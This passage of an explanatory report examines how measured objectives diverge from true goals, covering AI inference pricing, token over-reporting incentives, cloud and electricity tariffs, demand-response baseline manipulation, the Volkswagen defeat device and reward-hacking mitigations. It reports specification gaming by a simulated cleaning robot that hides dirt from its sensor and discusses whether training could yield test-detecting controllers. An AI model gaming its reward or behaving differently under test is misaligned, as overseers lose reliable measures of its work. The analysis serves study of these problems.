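These results follow from subtracting one profit from another, so they are certain if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that customers buy the service either way, so the table omits answer quality. A model firm that charges per token and pays a flat fee for capacity gains from every additional attempt, even useless ones. Under a fixed price, a cloud company that receives a flat fee or a share gains by stopping early, even if one more attempt would have found the right answer.

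### When per-token pricing is better

To quantify the model, Feng and Stiller ran five AI model deployments on 106 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with either one or eight attempts per problem. Their software delivered the first attempt that passed screening tests, or nothing if none did. They measured right and wrong answers, delays, token counts and machine use. They took prices from archived price lists, which they had for three of the deployments, and assumed cost rates such as $2.40 per GPU hour. The contract outcomes are therefore calculated from measured performance, and no company changed its prices.

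The amounts below are per 1,000 requests in one run of Qwen3.8 with its reasoning mode off. The two companies split the customer's payment equally, and the fixed price is an average of the per-token bills for one and eight attempts.

| | Per token, one attempt | Per token, eight attempts | Fixed price, one attempt | Fixed price, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's bill | $14.27 | $98.55 | $57.77 | $57.77 |
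| Running cost | $18.67 | $37.15 | $18.67 | $37.15 |
| Model firm's profit | $7.13 | $49.27 | $28.89 | $28.89 |
| Cloud company's profit | −$11.54 | $12.13 | $10.22 | −$8.26 |

Going from one attempt to eight multiplies the bill by almost seven but only doubles the cost. Under per-token pricing, the cloud company loses money on one attempt, so the companies offer eight. Under the fixed price, it loses money on eight, so they offer one. A single company that owned both businesses would make the same choices. The result held in all three repetitions, and for any cloud share between about 39 and 60 percent with the other settings unchanged.

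With a flat capacity fee of about $28.90 per 1,000 requests, per-token pricing leads to no service. The firm would collect only $14.27 for one attempt, less than the fee, and the cloud company would spend $37.15 on eight attempts, more than the fee. Eight attempts would have earned the two companies a combined $61.40. The fixed price still supports a service with one attempt.

Which pricing is better for everyone together depends on what the answers are worth. Eight attempts produced 19 more correct answers over the 106 problems, but also 8 more wrong ones, and customers waited longer. In this run, the extra attempts are worth their cost if the value of a correct answer exceeds

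$0.103 + 0.421d + 2.967h

where d is the loss from a wrong answer and h is the cost of an hour's waiting. The first term is the extra running cost per additional correct answer, about 10 cents.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the customer $1, waiting costs nothing, and the customer has no other way to get an answer. The threshold is then 52 cents. Feng and Stiller's conditions for customers to buy imply that customers will buy the fixed-price service if a correct answer is worth more than 28 cents to them, and the per-token service if it is worth more than 38 cents. The fixed price is therefore better between 28 and 52 cents, and per-token pricing is better above that. If wrong answers also cost nothing, per-token pricing is better whenever customers would buy both services.

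Waiting can matter far more than errors. The formula implies that eight attempts took about 32 minutes longer, so the threshold rises to about $59 for a programmer whose waiting time costs $20 an hour. The experiment processed up to 16 problems at a time, and a service designed for quick replies would probably have a much lower threshold.

### Prices based only on the visible answer

A fixed price protects customers from paying for useless computation, but the seller can lose money when the customer's request determines how much computation is needed. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* for x402, a protocol that lets software agents pay for web services one request at a time. A seller on x402 may buy reasoning from a model company and pay for the hidden tokens, but charge a price based only on what the customer sees.

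Suppose two requests produce the same 100-token visible answer. The easy request needs no hidden reasoning and costs the seller 1 cent. The hard one needs 1,500 hidden reasoning tokens and costs 16 cents. If the price depends only on the visible answer, the seller has to charge the same for both.

| Price | Easy request: price ÷ cost | Hard request: cost ÷ price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 | 16 |
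| 4 cents | 4 | 4 |
| 16 cents | 16 | 1 |

The two ratios always multiply to 16, because the price P cancels:

(P / lowest cost) × (highest cost / P) = highest cost / lowest cost

Ling and colleagues prove that if a model can use up to Θ hidden tokens for each visible one, and a hidden token costs at least as much as a visible one, no price based on the visible answer can keep both ratios below √(1 + Θ). In the example Θ is 15, so at least one ratio must be 4 or more. Counting the visible tokens more accurately doesn't help, since the missing information isn't in them.

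The seller can avoid any loss by charging 16 cents, but then it overcharges everyone with an easy request. It can also profit by charging slightly more than the average cost, which is 1.15 cents if one request in a hundred is hard. This works only while the mix of requests stays the same. Customers pay nothing extra for hidden computation, so this pricing is most attractive to people with hard requests. If half the requests were hard, the average cost would be 8.5 cents.

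In June 2026, Ling and colleagues examined a public registry of 24,875 x402 listings. They found that up to 2,835 sold services with variable computation, such as research, writing and programming, and that almost all of these charged a single fixed amount. Only 12 of the AI services among them used a payment scheme that can adjust to the cost. The median price was 1 cent. The counts are based on what sellers on a live system declared, so they are good evidence that fixed pricing is common for such services. They don't show how much the cost of each service varies, or whether any customer has exploited the fixed price.

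### Token counts that customers cannot check

Per-token pricing avoids the seller's problem by charging for hidden computation, but it relies on the provider to count tokens honestly. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that customers can't verify the count even for text they can see, because a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. In their example, the word "Damascus" could be one token or four. Reporting four when the model used one quadruples the charge without changing the text or the cost of producing it. They prove that per-token pricing gives providers a financial incentive to overstate the count.

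The proposed solution is to charge per character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the model splits it, so the customer can check the charge. If tokens average four characters, a price of $2.50 per million tokens corresponds to 62.5 cents per million characters. A million occurrences of the word would then cost $5, whereas under per-token pricing they would cost $2.50 if each were reported as one token and $10 if each were reported as four.

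Charging per character creates a smaller mismatch. The cost of generating text depends on the number of tokens, so the provider earns less on text with few characters per token. Charging per character also can't settle disputes about hidden reasoning, because customers can't count the characters in text they never see.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes another option, a statistical test that an independent auditor runs by sending a provider one query after another. In experiments with open models and a range of simulated reporting policies, the test detected false reports after fewer than about 70 outputs, with a chance below 5 percent of accusing an honest provider. Hoque and colleagues argue that an audit based on evidence from the provider cannot guarantee a true count. None of this work shows that any company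 over-reports its tokens.

A bill can also leave out the token count entirely. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a design in which providers bid for a customer's queries. A platform grades the answers and sends most queries to the lowest bidder whose quality is high enough. The payment depends on the other providers' bids, so a provider that generates extra tokens pays for them itself. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, the cheapest qualified provider's margin ranged from 10 to 71 percent, depending on the task and the quality required. The grade becomes part of the measured objective in this design, so it has to reflect what the customer wants.

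### Billing by requested processor share

Many customers rent computing power instead of buying answers, and their jobs often share a machine. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning jobs to machines, a customer requests a guaranteed minimum of processor time for each job. A job can use more than it requested when other jobs leave the processor idle, unless someone has set an upper limit.

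Suppose a machine has four processor cores. Job A requests 3 cores and job B requests 0.5. While A uses only 1 core, B can use the other 3. If B does so and is billed by its request, its owner pays for a sixth of the cores it uses. When A becomes busy, B falls back to about 0.57 cores, its share of the four in proportion to the two requests.

Shetty, Shwartz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CPU-Limits kill Performance* that customers can exploit such a tariff by making small requests and using the spare processor time on emptier machines. Citing a talk about Borg, Google's cluster management system, they report that Borg had this problem and that Google fixed it by changing how Borg assigns jobs to machines. The evidence is second-hand but concerns a working system. They do not say how much processor time was involved.

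B's extra use may cost the operator little, because the processor time would otherwise be idle. In a test by Shetty and colleagues, a job that stayed within its request did not slow down when a neighbouring job exceeded its request. But the operator loses income if customers who need 3 cores learn to request half a core. Jobs can also compete for memory bandwidth and cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor), which a processor request doesn't reserve.

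A limit equal to the request would close the gap, but it can make programs much slower. When Shetty and colleagues limited processor use for one of an application's 19 components, the application's slowest responses took five times as long, although that component used no less processor time overall.

Charging for actual processor use can make customers pay more for worse performance. Some programs keep the processor busy while they wait for work, and a job can need more processor time because other jobs on the machine have filled the cache. Shetty and colleagues suggest charging according to the response time a customer asks for. They point out that this price would also have to depend on how empty a machine the job needs, because otherwise customers could get a nearly empty machine at no extra charge by demanding very fast responses.

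### A bill that never falls when use rises

McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025, revised 2026), in *Agora*, propose charging for several measured resources at once. Cloud companies usually rent out GPUs by the hour, whatever the customer does with them. Agora's bill instead adds up

occupancy charge + Σ (rate of resource r × use of resource r)

over the rental period. The three resources are the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, the bandwidth of the GPU's memory, and traffic between GPUs. The final bill can't go below 25 percent or above 150 percent of the ordinary hourly price.

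Because no rate is negative, using more of any priced resource never lowers the bill, even with the upper and lower bounds. Customers therefore can't save money by padding, which means running useless work to make a machine look busier. Padding could save them money under a tariff that gave discounts for high utilisation.

The proof doesn't cover a customer who uses less of one resource and more of another. McDougall and colleagues set the rates so that total revenue from existing customers stays the same before the cap applies. A quarter of the hourly price pays for occupancy, and the rest is split equally among the three resources at their average levels of use. The less customers use a resource on average, the higher its rate, regardless of what the resource costs the provider.

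Suppose a machine normally rents for $40 an hour, and average use is 2 percent of capacity for arithmetic and 20 percent for memory bandwidth. Each resource has to bring in $10 an hour at average use, so one percentage point costs $5 for arithmetic and 50 cents for bandwidth. A customer rewrites a program to use one point less arithmetic and four points more bandwidth. If a point of either resource really costs the provider $1, the change has these effects:

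| Change | Effect on the bill | Effect on the provider's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point less arithmetic | −$5 | −$1 |
| 4 points more bandwidth | +$2 | +$4 |
| Total | −$3 | +$3 |

The bill falls while the true cost rises because the resource with the higher rate costs the provider less. McDougall and colleagues don't want to stop customers from switching to a mix that is cheaper to serve, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out switches that lower only the bill, since their rates don't track the provider's marginal costs.

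Although the bill never falls as use increases, it can stay flat. In the example, the bill is capped at $60 an hour, so a customer whose use would otherwise cost $80 can use more at no extra charge, much as customers can during the busiest intervals under percentile billing. The formula also leaves out some things entirely, such as how much of the GPU's memory a job occupies.

McDougall and colleagues measured 321 ways of running language models on one machine with eight GPUs. Even without the most extreme 5 percent at each end, memory bandwidth use varied by a factor of 45. Agora's bills would have ranged from 0.26 to 1.5 times the ordinary price, and without the cap the highest would have been 2.01 times. These measurements are good evidence that use can vary widely at the same hourly price.

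The effect on revenue comes from a simulation in which customers leave if their bill exceeds what they are willing to pay, and new ones join if it falls far enough. With no demand beyond what the customer model implied, revenue fell by 1.8 percent at the median and rose in only 32 percent of cases. With twice as many customers whom the ordinary price had kept out, revenue rose by 23 percent at the median. The simulated customers could only accept or refuse a bill, not rewrite their programs to lower it, so the simulation doesn't test how much the mismatch between rates and costs would matter.

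## What customers and manufacturers did under real tariffs and tests

Unlike the simulated customers in the test of Agora, real customers can change how they operate to lower a bill, and some earn millions of dollars by doing so. The cases below come from electricity tariffs and car regulation, where regulators or researchers measured the response. None was a controlled experiment, so what people did is usually easier to establish than what they would have done under a different rule.

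### Four quarter-hours a year in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Texas divides the cost of high-voltage lines among customers according to how much they draw in only four 15-minute intervals a year, when total demand peaks in each month from June to September. Large customers pay this coincident-peak charge directly, while households pay for transmission by the kilowatt-hour.

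A report by the consultancy Charles River Associates, which ERCOT's Collins (2026) presented in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, puts the 2025 transmission rate at $68.55 per kW. A customer who draws 10 MW less in all four quarter-hours that set the charge saves $685,500 the following year. Those intervals total one hour, so the customer saves $68,550 per megawatt-hour not used. By comparison, ERCOT caps offers in its wholesale energy market at $5,000 per megawatt-hour. Using more electricity in any of the other 35,036 quarter-hours of the year adds nothing to the transmission charge.

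Customers learn only afterwards which intervals counted, so they cut their use on many hot afternoons, and some retailers sell advice on when to cut. These cuts make peaks harder to forecast. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* points out that large users can prevent an expected peak by reducing their demand.

The Charles River report uses an ERCOT survey of 24 days in summer 2024. Customers reduced demand by an average of 3,509 MW between 4 and 5 p.m., when the monthly peak often occurs. They reduced it by an average of only 1,331 MW in the hour with the highest *net load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output. That hour usually came between 7 and 9 p.m., when little solar power was left.

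ERCOT chose those 24 days because the afternoon cuts were at least 2,500 MW, so the average doesn't describe a typical summer day and exaggerates the contrast with the evening. A smaller ERCOT analysis avoided this problem by using the day with the highest net load in each summer month of 2023. On 20 June, households in retailers' programmes cut their use by 25 percent between 4 and 5 p.m. but by only 3.45 percent in the net-load peak hour. Retailers probably had reasons other than the transmission charge for making those cuts in the afternoon, such as energy prices. According to REPAIR's *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable, Innovative Rates*, a retailer saves about $94 a year by cutting household demand by one megawatt in the peak intervals, compared with $68,550 for a large customer.

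### Relief at the peak and costs for other customers

Defenders of the charge can point out that customers cut back on 18 August 2025, when demand reached that summer's maximum of 83,878 MW. Woodfin and Collins (2025), in *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review*, estimate that demand would have reached 88,530 MW without these cuts. They attribute 3,151 MW of the difference to cryptocurrency mines and 1,501 MW to customers avoiding the peak charge. The estimate adds the largest cut by each group, so it is too high if those cuts came at different times. Mines also switch off when energy is expensive, so the charge may account for only part of their response.

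If the grid needs enough lines to meet the summer peak, a lower peak can save money on new lines. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, also told the state regulator that the method is simple, predictable and long-established, and that it encourages investment in flexible equipment.

ERCOT nevertheless calls the present response "misaligned", because customers cut much less at net-load peaks and the charge gives them no incentive to cut outside summer. This criticism is mainly about a shortage of generation, whereas the charge pays for transmission. The Charles River report says that the charge was not designed to meet ERCOT's operational needs. A charge could be a fair way to pay for power lines even if it did little to relieve the evening shortage.

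In a March 2026 draft report, staff at the Texas utility regulator found that some large industrial customers lower their payments without a matching reduction in the costs they cause, according to Mondaq's *Request For Comments On Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). For example, a data centre that draws 100 MW all year except on a few summer afternoons may still need transmission lines that can carry 100 MW the rest of the time. The staff also found that measuring demand at four summer peaks misses winter shortages.

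When a large customer avoids the charge, others pay more for the existing lines. Suppose the lines cost $10 million a year, and factories and households each draw 50 MW in the four peak intervals, so each group pays $5 million. If the factories cut their draw in those intervals to 25 MW, the lines still cost $10 million, but households now account for two thirds of the measured demand. They pay $6.67 million, and the factories save $1.67 million.

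REPAIR, a group of three electricity retailers, quotes staff figures showing that Texas households used 34.5 percent of the electricity in 2024 but bore 46.7 percent of the transmission cost. Avoidance by large customers doesn't explain the whole gap, since air conditioning makes household demand unusually high on summer afternoons. In the area served by the Houston utility CenterPoint, the gap grew from 12.6 percentage points in 2018 to 16 in 2023. REPAIR attributes the growth to larger cuts by big customers. That is plausible, but the figures alone don't rule out other changes in how people use electricity. REPAIR's members would also benefit from a billing option they propose in the same document. NRG, which owns retailers and power plants, likewise argues that the method shifts costs to households.

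### The Texas review in 2026

A 2025 state law requires the regulator to amend its rules by 31 December 2026. In July, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026), in *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery*, proposed these changes:

| | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks that count | 4, from June to September | 12, one in each month |
| Length of each interval | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
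| Large customer that draws nothing at the peaks | No charge for its peak use | Charge based on a minimum demand |

The twelve intervals would total six hours. At the 2025 rate, avoiding all of them would save $11,425 per megawatt-hour, a sixth of the present figure but still more than twice the cap on energy offers. Customers would also have to predict peaks in spring and autumn, when hot weather is a less useful guide. Avoiding the peaks would therefore be harder and less profitable, but probably still worthwhile for some customers.

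REPAIR quotes a staff simulation in which moving to 12 peaks lowers the household share of the cost by about 3.1 percentage points. REPAIR itself calculates that this would save a household $16.73 a year, but that moving to six peaks would cost it an extra $4.82. Counting more peaks therefore doesn't always help households.

The minimum demand would limit avoidance more directly, but changes in peak demand below the minimum would not affect a customer's transmission charges. A data centre with an 80 MW minimum, for example, would save nothing on transmission by cutting its draw at the peak from 80 MW to zero, so it would have less reason to avoid the peak even when the grid needs relief. The commission proposed to fix the minimum for 20 years and asked for comments on whether it should instead decline over time or depend partly on use at the peaks.

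Kovaleski reports in *Oncor analysis projects $1.2B in Texas residential transmission savings over 10 years* that the changes were still only proposals in November 2026. Oncor, the state's largest transmission utility, projects that its residential customers would each save about $35 a year if the commission adopts the reforms and 60 gigawatts of new large loads connect, or about $15.50 if 35 gigawatts connect. Both projections include savings from more customers sharing the cost, so they don't show what the reforms would achieve alone.

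### Paid reductions that did not occur

A Texas customer who cuts use at the peak really does draw less from the grid. Programmes that pay for *demand response* can pay for a reduction that exists only on paper, because they have to estimate what the customer would otherwise have used:

payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

A meter can record only the customer's actual use. The baseline is an estimate, usually based on the customer's past use, so a customer can increase the payment by using more before the programme starts.

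ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, paid for reductions in this way from 2005 to 2012. Two paper mills in Maine had their own generators and could change how much they bought from the grid without changing how much paper they made. This is how the method works with invented figures:

| | Mill's total use | Own generation | Bought from the grid | Reduction credited |
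|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 100 MW | 90 MW | 10 MW | |
| While the baseline is set | 100 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW | |
| After joining the programme | 100 MW | 90 MW | 10 MW | 40 MW |

The mill returns to normal operation and collects payment for a reduction of 40 MW. The programme usually recalculated the baseline each day, which would soon have lowered it to reflect the mill's normal purchases of 10 MW. However, it skipped the recalculation on days when it accepted a customer's bid to reduce demand, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) explains. A customer could therefore keep an inflated baseline indefinitely by bidding every day at the lowest permitted price.

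Enforcement staff at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) concluded that the Rumford mill had deliberately turned down its generator while the baseline was set, which cost the mill $120,000. Over more than six months in 2007 and 2008, New England's consumers then paid about $3.34 million for reductions that never occurred. Rumford received $2.84 million of this, almost 24 times what it had spent to raise the baseline.

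The penalties were much larger than the gain. Rumford agreed in March 2013 to pay $10 million and return the $2.84 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*. That August, FERC also ruled against the mill in Lincoln, Rumford's consultant, Competitive Energy Services, and the consultant's managing partner, Richard Silkman. Bangor Daily News' *FERC claims Lincoln Paper manipulated energy market, seeks $4.4M in penalties* (2012) reports alleged payments of $445,901 in the Lincoln case, of which the mill received $379,016. Lincoln disputed the charges, and an interview in Mainebiz's *How 3 ME companies met with charges of market manipulation* includes the objection that FERC had miscalculated the gain. Later in 2013, FERC asked a federal court to affirm the penalties (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC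 Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand Response Cases*, 2013).

These records give unusually precise figures for the money involved, but they cover only cases that investigators noticed and pursued, so they can't show how common inflated baselines were. They are also weak evidence of whether a learned controller would do the same. According to FERC, an adviser devised Rumford's plan. A controller learning by trial and error would have to incur higher costs for days before it earned anything, and then learn that daily bids kept the baseline in place. The cooling controller in Brisbane failed to learn a simpler delayed effect, the link between its decisions and the week's peak.

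A baseline can also lead a programme to pay customers who haven't responded, even when everyone is honest. If a factory had already planned to close for maintenance, its metered use falls below the baseline anyway. Random errors in the baseline can have the same effect, especially if the programme counts only a customer's best results. ERCOT has proposed paying retailers for cuts in household demand. In summer, the payment would be based on the six largest reductions in the eight hours with the highest net load. Suppose a retailer's customers do nothing, and the errors in their estimated baseline are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The retailer would on average get credit for a reduction of 3.8 MW across the best six hours, even though the errors average out to zero across all eight.

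### Subsidised batteries in California

California's Self-Generation Incentive Program pays part of the cost of batteries in homes and businesses. One of its aims is to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but a business that owns a battery usually runs it to lower its own electricity bill. In the programme's earlier years, the tariffs did not charge for emissions based on which power plants were running.

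A battery returns less energy than it takes in. Its use therefore lowers emissions only if

emissions rate when discharging > emissions rate when charging ÷ efficiency

where each rate is the extra emissions from generating one more kilowatt-hour at that time. Take a battery with an efficiency of 80 percent and a gas plant that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. If that plant supplies the extra electricity in both periods, charging with 100 kWh adds 40 kg of emissions and discharging the remaining 80 kWh avoids only 32 kg. The battery adds 8 kg, although it may save its owner a good deal of money by lowering a demand charge.

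The consultancy Itron evaluated the programme for the California Public Utilities Commission, using metered data from the batteries and estimates of the grid's marginal emissions. Its 2016 and 2017 evaluations found that the commercial batteries increased emissions overall, even though they helped customers reduce their own peaks. Emissions rose because the batteries lost energy and because the hours when they saved their owners the most money were often not the hours when they would have avoided the most emissions.

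In August 2019, the commission made emissions part of the objective. It introduced a signal that estimates the grid's marginal emissions every five minutes and forecasts them so that battery operators can plan ahead. New commercial systems had to reduce emissions by at least 5 kg a year for each kilowatt-hour of capacity or lose part of their subsidy. For a 1,000 kWh battery that fully discharges 250 times a year, that is a net reduction of 0.02 kg per kWh delivered, a twentieth of what the gas plant in the example emits per kWh. The requirement is therefore modest for a battery that charges at the right times.

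Evaluations of later years reported that the programme's batteries reduced emissions overall. The signal probably helped, but California's utilities were also moving their most expensive hours from the afternoon to the evening, when solar output falls and gas plants supply more of the electricity. More of the newer batteries were also in homes with solar panels. Comparing the years before and after 2019 can't separate these effects, and the commission did not randomly assign which batteries received the signal.

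This case is closer to a learned controller than the paper mills are, because software typically decides when commercial batteries charge and discharge. But the evaluations measured the effects of many owners' systems and do not show whether any of the software learned its strategy through training or followed rules engineers wrote.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Car makers in the European Union must meet limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars they sell. For many years, the measured objective came from a laboratory test in which a car follows a fixed speed pattern on rollers. The test leaves out much of what affects fuel use on the road, including high motorway speeds, individual driving habits and most use of air conditioning.

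*From Laboratory to Road*, a series of reports from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares official fuel consumption figures with records from drivers, leasing companies and magazines for more than a million cars. Actual consumption was about 8 percent above the official figure for cars from 2001 and about 40 percent above it by the mid-2010s. A car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 km would use about 5.4 litres on the road if it dated from 2001 and about 7 litres if it dated from 2015. Much of the official improvement over those years therefore did not occur on the road.

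Manufacturers could legally widen the gap, for instance by choosing a favourable version of the car and testing it with low-resistance tyres, or by fully charging the battery beforehand so that the engine had less work to do. Some technologies also work better in the test than in normal traffic. An engine that switches off when the car stops saves a lot of fuel in a test with many stops, but little on a motorway. It does save fuel in a city, so a gap of this kind is not necessarily evidence of cheating.

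The EU began replacing the test in 2017 with a longer, more demanding one called WLTP. The ICCT later used reports from German drivers to estimate that the gap under the new test grew from about 8 percent for cars from 2018 to 14 percent for cars from 2022. The new test brought official figures closer to reality, but the trend suggests that manufacturers were again improving their test results faster than their cars' performance on the road.

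Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, so the EU also required new cars to measure it on board. In 2024, the European Commission published results for about 600,000 cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24 percent more fuel than their official figures, and diesel cars about 18 percent more. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted about 3.5 times their official figure.

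The plug-in hybrid gap depends mostly on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity. If a car emits 175 g of carbon dioxide per km with its engine running and nothing on its battery, then

average emissions = 175 × (1 − share of distance driven on electricity)

Average emissions are 28 g/km at an electric share of 84 percent and about 128 g/km at 27 percent. These are close to the figures the campaign group Transport & Environment reported in a 2025 analysis of on-board data. It found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had official emissions of 28 g/km but emitted about 135 g/km on the road, nearly five times as much. It put the assumed electric share at 84 percent and the real one at 27 percent.

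Manufacturers could not have closed this gap by engineering alone, because they don't decide whether drivers charge their cars. Drivers of company cars may not pay for their own petrol, which gives them little reason to plug in. But under the official figure, manufacturers benefited from selling plug-in hybrids whether or not buyers charged them. The EU has since lowered the share of driving it assumes is electric for new models, starting in 2025.

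### Tuning and defeat devices

A *defeat device* changes how a car's engine is controlled between the laboratory and the road, whereas a car with low-resistance tyres may do better in the laboratory with the same engine controls in both places. EU law defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal use. The law bans these devices, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

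Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test and reduced their effect on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. These gases harm people nearby, so neither the manufacturer nor the driver paid for most of the damage. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

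Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. The software had no way to detect that these drives were tests, so the results served as a held-out measure. In 2017 the EU added on-road tests with similar equipment, which made software that could detect a laboratory test much less useful.

The law has been less clear about software that responds to temperature. Some manufacturers reduced their emission controls when the air was colder than 15°C or warmer than 33°C, and argued that this protected the engine. Laboratory tests took place between those temperatures, but much of Europe is colder than 15°C for a large part of the year. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such software was a defeat device, and that protecting the engine could not justify it if the software had to operate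 for most of the year.

Volkswagen's engineers knew about the test and wrote software to recognise it. Training could produce the same behaviour without such a plan only if the controller's inputs distinguished the test from ordinary driving and cleaner running worsened something else that the training rewarded, such as fuel economy. A controller without those inputs would have to run the engine the same way in both settings, although it could still be tuned too closely to the test. The car cases show that the incentive can be strong enough for people to build such a system, but not how readily training would produce one.

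## Trials of ways to close the gap

European Union regulators reduced the gap in car testing by replacing the laboratory test and adding on-road measurements. Designers of controllers and AI models can similarly add a penalty to the objective for what it omits, limit how far they optimise it, or check the result with another measure. Most trials of these remedies took place in simulations, where researchers could also record the true objective.

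### Pricing known exploits

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Hilda Osei trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the measured reward is the rise in this count. The true reward is the number of units that reach the bin. The robot can earn measured reward without true reward by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

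A robot trained on the sensor alone delivered nothing. Osei writes that it discovered both exploits, though in the reported final run it only covered dirt. Osei then trained a second robot that lost 2 points for each unit it covered and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

| Final run | Sensor reward only | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the sensor count | 2 | 3 |
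| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units picked up but not delivered | 0 | 1 |

Any unit that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in exactly one of the last three rows, so in every episode

rise in sensor count = units delivered + units covered or abandoned

Subtracting the last term from the sensor count would give the true reward exactly. Osei subtracts it twice, which leaves the number of units delivered minus the number covered or abandoned. The robot never receives the true reward, but the designer has in effect rebuilt it from things that are easier to observe. The identity also guarantees that if a program stopped every episode before the added cost exceeded K units, the robot would deliver at least the rise in the sensor count minus K. Osei proves this but did not train a robot under such a limit.

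The identity holds because Osei designed the grid and knew every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt off the edge, the count would rise without a delivery or any added cost. The result shows that a price can remove an exploit the designer has already found, but not that it protects against others.

Even the known exploits did not disappear completely, since the second robot still abandoned one unit. Discounting may be part of the reason. The robot earns 1 point when it picks up dirt but receives the 2-point penalty only at the end of the episode. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95 per step, a penalty 14 steps away counts for only 0.98 points, so picking up dirt and keeping it can still yield a net gain. Applying the penalty at pickup and returning the points on delivery would avoid this.

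The second robot also had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's true performance fell back towards the first robot's, so the added cost was probably not enough by itself. Osei used a single layout and did not test the cost and the demonstrations separately.

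### A price that adjusts during training

A designer who knows what to penalize still has to decide how large the penalty should be. The controller still gains from the exploit if the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large can stop it from doing its job. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026), the training process sets the size of the penalty.

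The task is to charge electric vehicles while following a schedule of electricity that the operator bought the day before. The measured objective is the tracking error, which is how far the charging power strays from that schedule. It omits the load on the local transformers and how full the cars are when they leave. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues make both of these into constraints and give each a price. After each batch of training days, the program measures the average violation v and updates the price:

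running total = previous running total + 2v

price = running total + 5v

The running total adds up past violations, while the 5v term depends only on the latest one. Suppose the price of overloading starts at 10 and the controller overloads transformers by 3 kWh a day. The running total rises to 16 and the price to 31. If the overload then falls to 1 kWh, the total is 18 and the price 23. Once the overload reaches zero, the price drops to 18 and stays there. The running total never falls, because the target for overload is zero and the violation can't be negative.

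They compared the trained controller with Round-Robin, a simple rule that charges cars in turn and ignores transformer limits. One simulation covered a district with 600 charging points, and the other covered a single small transformer that also served households. The controller's figures are averages over five training runs, each tested on the same 100 days.

| | District, Round-Robin | District, learned | One transformer, Round-Robin | One transformer, learned |
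|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload per day | 3.59 kWh | 0.0017 kWh | 1.86 kWh | 0.0014 kWh |
| Days with an overload | 77% | 0.4% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Tracking error per day | 3,411 kWh | 2,494 kWh | 100 kWh | 122 kWh |
| Average charge on departure, relative to target | 95.9% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 98.5% |

The remaining overloads were rare and small. The district had two in 500 simulated days, each lasting 15 minutes, and the worse one exceeded the transformer's limit by 1.35 percent. The single transformer had three, and the worst was 3.9 percent over. A drawback of the price there was that the controller followed the purchased schedule less closely than Round-Robin did.

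Adjusting the price was not essential, since fixed prices chosen by hand did just as well in the district. At the single transformer, the same fixed prices left cars with less charge, but a short search found another fixed pair that served drivers better than the adjusting prices. A third pair led to overloads on 27 percent of days. The update rule's advantage is that one setting worked in both places without a search.

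The method can also fail. When Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues let the controller make only small changes to Round-Robin's commands, it couldn't avoid every overload, so the price kept rising without eliminating them. When 10 percent of the signals about whether a car was charging or full were wrong, the share of days with an overload at the single transformer rose from 0.6 to 13.4 percent. The controller also overloaded transformers while it was learning, so the researchers recommend training it only in simulation.

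A hard limit may be simpler where the operator can measure the load in time to act on it. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues added a step that scales down the charging commands whenever they would exceed the transformer's limit. With it, Round-Robin caused no overloads at the single transformer and delivered only 1.9 percent less energy. Round-Robin still tracked the schedule better than the learned controller, though cars left with slightly less charge. Singh's limit on latency in network scheduling is a similar constraint.

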